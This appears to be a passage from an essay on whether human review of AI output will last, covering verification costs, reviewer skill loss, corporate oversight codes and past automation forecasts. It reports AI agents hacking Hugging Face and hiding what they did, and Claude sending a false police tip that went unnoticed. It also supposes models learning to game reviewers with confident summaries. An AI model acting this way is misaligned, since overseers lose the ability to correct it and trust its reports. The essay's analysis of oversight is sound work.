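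The forecast also requires people to remain useful as controllers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks that require thought, and they give chess as an example. Software may be becoming another. In June 2026, METR's hardest software tasks could no longer be used to put an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. People could still decide what a program should do, but they might add less by checking how the AI wrote it.

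Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Even if they are right, one company can remove an approval step within months, as Anthropic did in Claude Code.

### When checking costs too much

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human verification will become the main limit on economic growth. In their model, a company automates a task when AI can do it for less than a worker's wage. The company has a person verify the result only if this costs less than it is willing to spend. When AI is cheap and checking is expensive, the company may use the AI without checking.

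The cost of verifying a result is

c = w × t / S

where w is the wage, t is the time it takes to find out whether the result is good, and S is the experience people have built up. People gain experience from routine work and deliberate practice, and lose it over time. Suppose it costs $100 to verify a report and the company will pay up to $150. If AI takes over half of the routine work that trained people, and no other practice replaces it, experience eventually halves and the cost of verification doubles to $200. The company then stops checking, even though the reports are as likely to be wrong as before.

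The volume of AI work makes this worse. Suppose, again with invented figures, that agents write 100 reports a day, a tenth of them are bad, and people have time to check 50. About 5 bad reports go unchecked. If the agents write 1,000 reports and people still check only 50, about 95 bad ones go unchecked, which is 19 times as many from 10 times the reports.

Catalini and colleagues therefore call today's human-in-the-loop arrangement "dynamically unstable". Companies hire fewer beginners, who would have become the next experts, and current experts' corrections become training data for the systems that may replace them. As evidence of the decline in hiring, Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." (Brynjolfsson,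 Chandar and Chen, August 2026) reports a gap of 19%. These figures fit the theory, but they measure employment rather than the ability to catch mistakes.

More training might not make checking cheaper, either. In an extension of the model, experts' pay rises faster than their experience, so checking costs more as they become more experienced. Training would then lower the cost only if it added enough experts to hold down their pay.

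Catalini and colleagues expect human verification to be scarce and valuable, but they also expect many companies to go without it. They expect companies to hire experts and check samples of the work where failure is expensive, as in healthcare, finance and defence. If a company doesn't have to pay for the harm it causes, they expect it to spend as little as possible on checking.

They also warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two may share blind spots. This is a good reason to keep testing the checker, but automated checks can still be useful. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did.

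### Control for now or for good

Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its AI on 14 September (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*). The code would require the company's AI never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to treat any breach of the code as a failure. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft asked for public comments over six weeks and plans to use the code in training. It wants the 37-page document to guide its models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

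*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its models, also asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight, even over its other ethical principles, during "the current period of AI development". Anthropic gives oversight this priority because training may have given Claude mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone noticing, including Claude. The company expects to relax the requirements as researchers get better at aligning models and understanding what happens inside them.

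Neither document predicts who will check AI. Both tell a model how to behave when people try to correct it, which helps only if somebody notices that it needs correcting. When Claude sent the false tip to Philadelphia police, Anthropic didn't notice for over two months, so during that time there was no correction for Claude to resist. A company could follow either document while using a review queue, random samples or a small team that investigates alarms. Microsoft's "never" and Anthropic's "current period" are therefore not evidence of whether review queues will last.

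The two companies do differ on whether an AI system could earn more independence. Anthropic expects to give Claude more freedom to use its own judgement as tools for sharing context and verifying claims improve. That is reasonable, since a rule that suits an unreliable system may be needlessly strict for a reliable one. But the constitution sets no date or measurable standard for the change, and it leaves final decisions on safety to Anthropic's official processes. Anthropic would therefore decide when to loosen oversight, and it would benefit from doing so. METR judged in October that Anthropic's evidence wasn't enough to confidently rule out misalignment, which suggests that it is still too early to give Claude more independence.

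Microsoft's rule is harder to weaken gradually, but it could become harmful if people often stopped systems that were right. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, gave a recent reason for accepting that risk. In July, roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done, according to BNN Bloomberg. The power to stop an agent is of little use to people whose only information about what it did comes from the agent itself.

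### Review as a bottleneck

In *The Shifting Bottleneck*, the blogger ashbhatia calls human-in-the-loop a "temporary narrative" that gave companies time to adopt AI. When a company automates one step, work piles up at the next step that needs a person. Coding agents, for example, leave senior engineers with more code than they can review, so the company looks for a way to automate the review too. ashbhatia would still have people specify what they want and validate the result, and thinks they can't delegate the validation "just yet".

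The argument explains why companies will want to remove reviewers, but not whether they should or will. Under Deming's rule, a slow check is worth making if the mistakes it prevents cost more than the check and the delay. Airlines would also like to avoid the expense of a second pilot, but airliners still have two pilots because nobody has shown that one would be as safe.

One of ashbhatia's examples shows how a check can disappear while people stay busy. Unilever reportedly used AI to filter out 80% of job applicants, which cut its hiring time by 90%. ashbhatia concludes that the bottleneck moved to the managers who interview the remaining candidates. But those managers never meet the applicants the software rejected, so however carefully they interview, they can't catch a good candidate who was wrongly filtered out.

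Jeremy Grifski, a senior lecturer with a background in software, draws a different conclusion from similar observations. In The Renegade Coder's *Human Review of AI Output Is Not the Path Forward*, he argues that reviewers can't keep up with AI and lose their own skills when they stop doing the work. He rejects AI reviewers as the solution and would prefer that people not hand this work to generative AI at all.

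Grifski relies mostly on his own experience, but he makes a good point that code review used to depend on trusting the author. He skims a colleague's code for sense and style and relies on the tests to verify its behaviour, because he trusts the person who wrote it. If a company reviews AI-written code the same way, the procedure looks unchanged, but it no longer has the trust in the author that made skimming reasonable.

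### Overseers who lose their skill

Mitchell and colleagues think human oversight could fail even if companies mean to keep it, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over when something unusual happens.

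Skill lost through reliance on automation can contribute to fatal accidents. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disengaged, leaving the pilots in control. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) describes how the crew then put a flyable aircraft into a fatal stall. Lost skill was only part of the cause, because the pilots had little recent experience of flying by hand but were also startled and faced many confusing warnings.

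Poor oversight of an AI system could also affect its next version. Developers often train models on people's approvals, so if tired reviewers approve whatever comes with a confident summary, the model may learn to write confident summaries instead of doing better work. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop, but don't show that it has happened in a deployed agent.

They also answer the objection that these problems are transitional and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. As evidence of decline, they cite users' own accounts and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Neither measures whether experienced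 reviewers miss more mistakes after several years.

In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers caught more defects after learning how their earlier solutions had performed. Reviewers' skill may therefore depend on practice and feedback, which companies can provide. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI and record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. They also suggest planting known errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. They acknowledge that employers could misuse such records to judge workers' performance.

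Another approach is to design tools that keep people practising. Autor and Manyika give the example of the heads-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in the pilot's line of sight while the pilot flies. Airlines have found that planes have fewer tail strikes and tyre blowouts when pilots land with these displays than when the plane lands itself. Autor and Manyika argue that if a person must be ready to prevent a catastrophe, the automation has fallen short of what was promised, and the company still has to maintain that person's expertise.

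According to an August 2025 forecast, AI probably wouldn't be ready to replace experts fully for most of the next decade. A company that stopped training reviewers now could run short of them well before then. If it had 100 experienced reviewers and a tenth of those remaining left each year, it would have about 48 after seven years and 35 after ten. It would need either new reviewers or an automated check that it had already tested against the original reviewers. If nobody had prepared a replacement, the company might keep its review queue even as the queue caught fewer mistakes.

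### How earlier forecasts turned out

Earlier forecasts about automation have been wrong in both directions. The following cases show some of the ways forecasters go wrong, but not how often, because people tend to remember the spectacular failures.

The US National Research Council's 1986 study of technology and women's employment weighed competing projections for clerical work. The economists Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin expected automation to sharply reduce clerical workers' share of employment by 2000, but Hunt and Hunt did not. The decline in secretaries, typists and stenographers by 1999 was closer to Leontief and Duchin's view, although companies were also hiring clerical staff for call centres.

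Hunt and Hunt were wrong mainly about the form typing would take, because people kept typing after the typing jobs had gone. The 1986 study also discussed the blurring line between secretaries and managers, which was a better clue to the future of typing than the number of jobs.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, made the opposite error. In 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both periods have now passed, and he has withdrawn the prediction. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than it did when Hinton spoke. ashbhatia also cites a 9% rise in demand for radiologists, so the growth may not be limited to one hospital.

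Hinton was more accurate about AI's ability to read scans than about the future of the profession. Autor and Manyika discuss an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists. Giving radiologists the tool's predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, because they often overruled predictions made with high confidence and followed uncertain ones. The tool also couldn't use the medical histories and conversations that radiologists rely on. Hinton was therefore wrong about how AI would change radiology as well as when, since AI took over part of the checking, as in the MASAI trial, but not the whole job.

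Following his advice would have caused a shortage of radiologists. If radiologists work for about 30 years, a ten-year halt in training would have left about a third of their posts empty. Hospitals couldn't have filled those posts quickly once the mistake became clear, because radiologists train for at least four years as residents.

Chess shows the opposite danger, of mistaking a temporary human advantage for a lasting one. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted games in which people played with a computer's help. In 2005, two amateurs using three computers won a tournament that included grandmasters who also used computers. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee wrote in 2011 that the best chess player was a team of people using computers, and saw this as an encouraging model for other work.

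In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a person on such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. It is hard to say exactly when this became true, but people who expected the partnership to last were wrong. The work of choosing good moves continued without the human partner.

Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so players can easily tell when a person no longer helps, and a bad move harms nobody outside the game. Approving a coding agent's commands resembles chess more than deciding whether to freeze a customer's account does. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' objections added almost nothing to what auto mode blocked on its own.

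Forecasters can also misjudge how soon a machine will work at all. General Motors opened a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, in 1984, and expected its robots to need so few people that it could leave the lights off. The robots tried to put Buick bumpers on Cadillacs and sprayed paint on one another, according to Autor and Manyika, and the company closed the plant in 1992. Factories have since automated much more of their work, so the forecast was wrong at least partly about timing.

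### What the questions ask

Precise numbers can hide a vague or irrelevant question. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. An AI system that passed every exam could still need someone to check its work in a hospital, and one that failed some of them could work without review in a call centre.

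Surveys have a similar problem. ashbhatia cites one by the staffing company Insight Global in which 93% of hiring managers thought human involvement was still essential when AI screened applicants, but doesn't give the wording of the question. Managers could have agreed because they wanted a person to check the AI by reading every rejected application, or only because they wanted to interview the final candidates. Hiring managers also have an interest in thinking themselves essential, and their opinion is about current hiring rather than the future.

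Autor and Manyika's forecast at least has a rough date, but it says that AI won't be ready "in a meaningful sense", so two people could disagree in 2035 about whether it was right. A better question would name the product, the check and the date, such as "What share of the shell commands that Claude Code runs in December 2028 will a person have approved individually?" The answer would settle a dispute about the form of oversight. To learn about its function too, forecasters would have to predict what share of planted dangerous commands will be stopped that month, whoever or whatever stops them.
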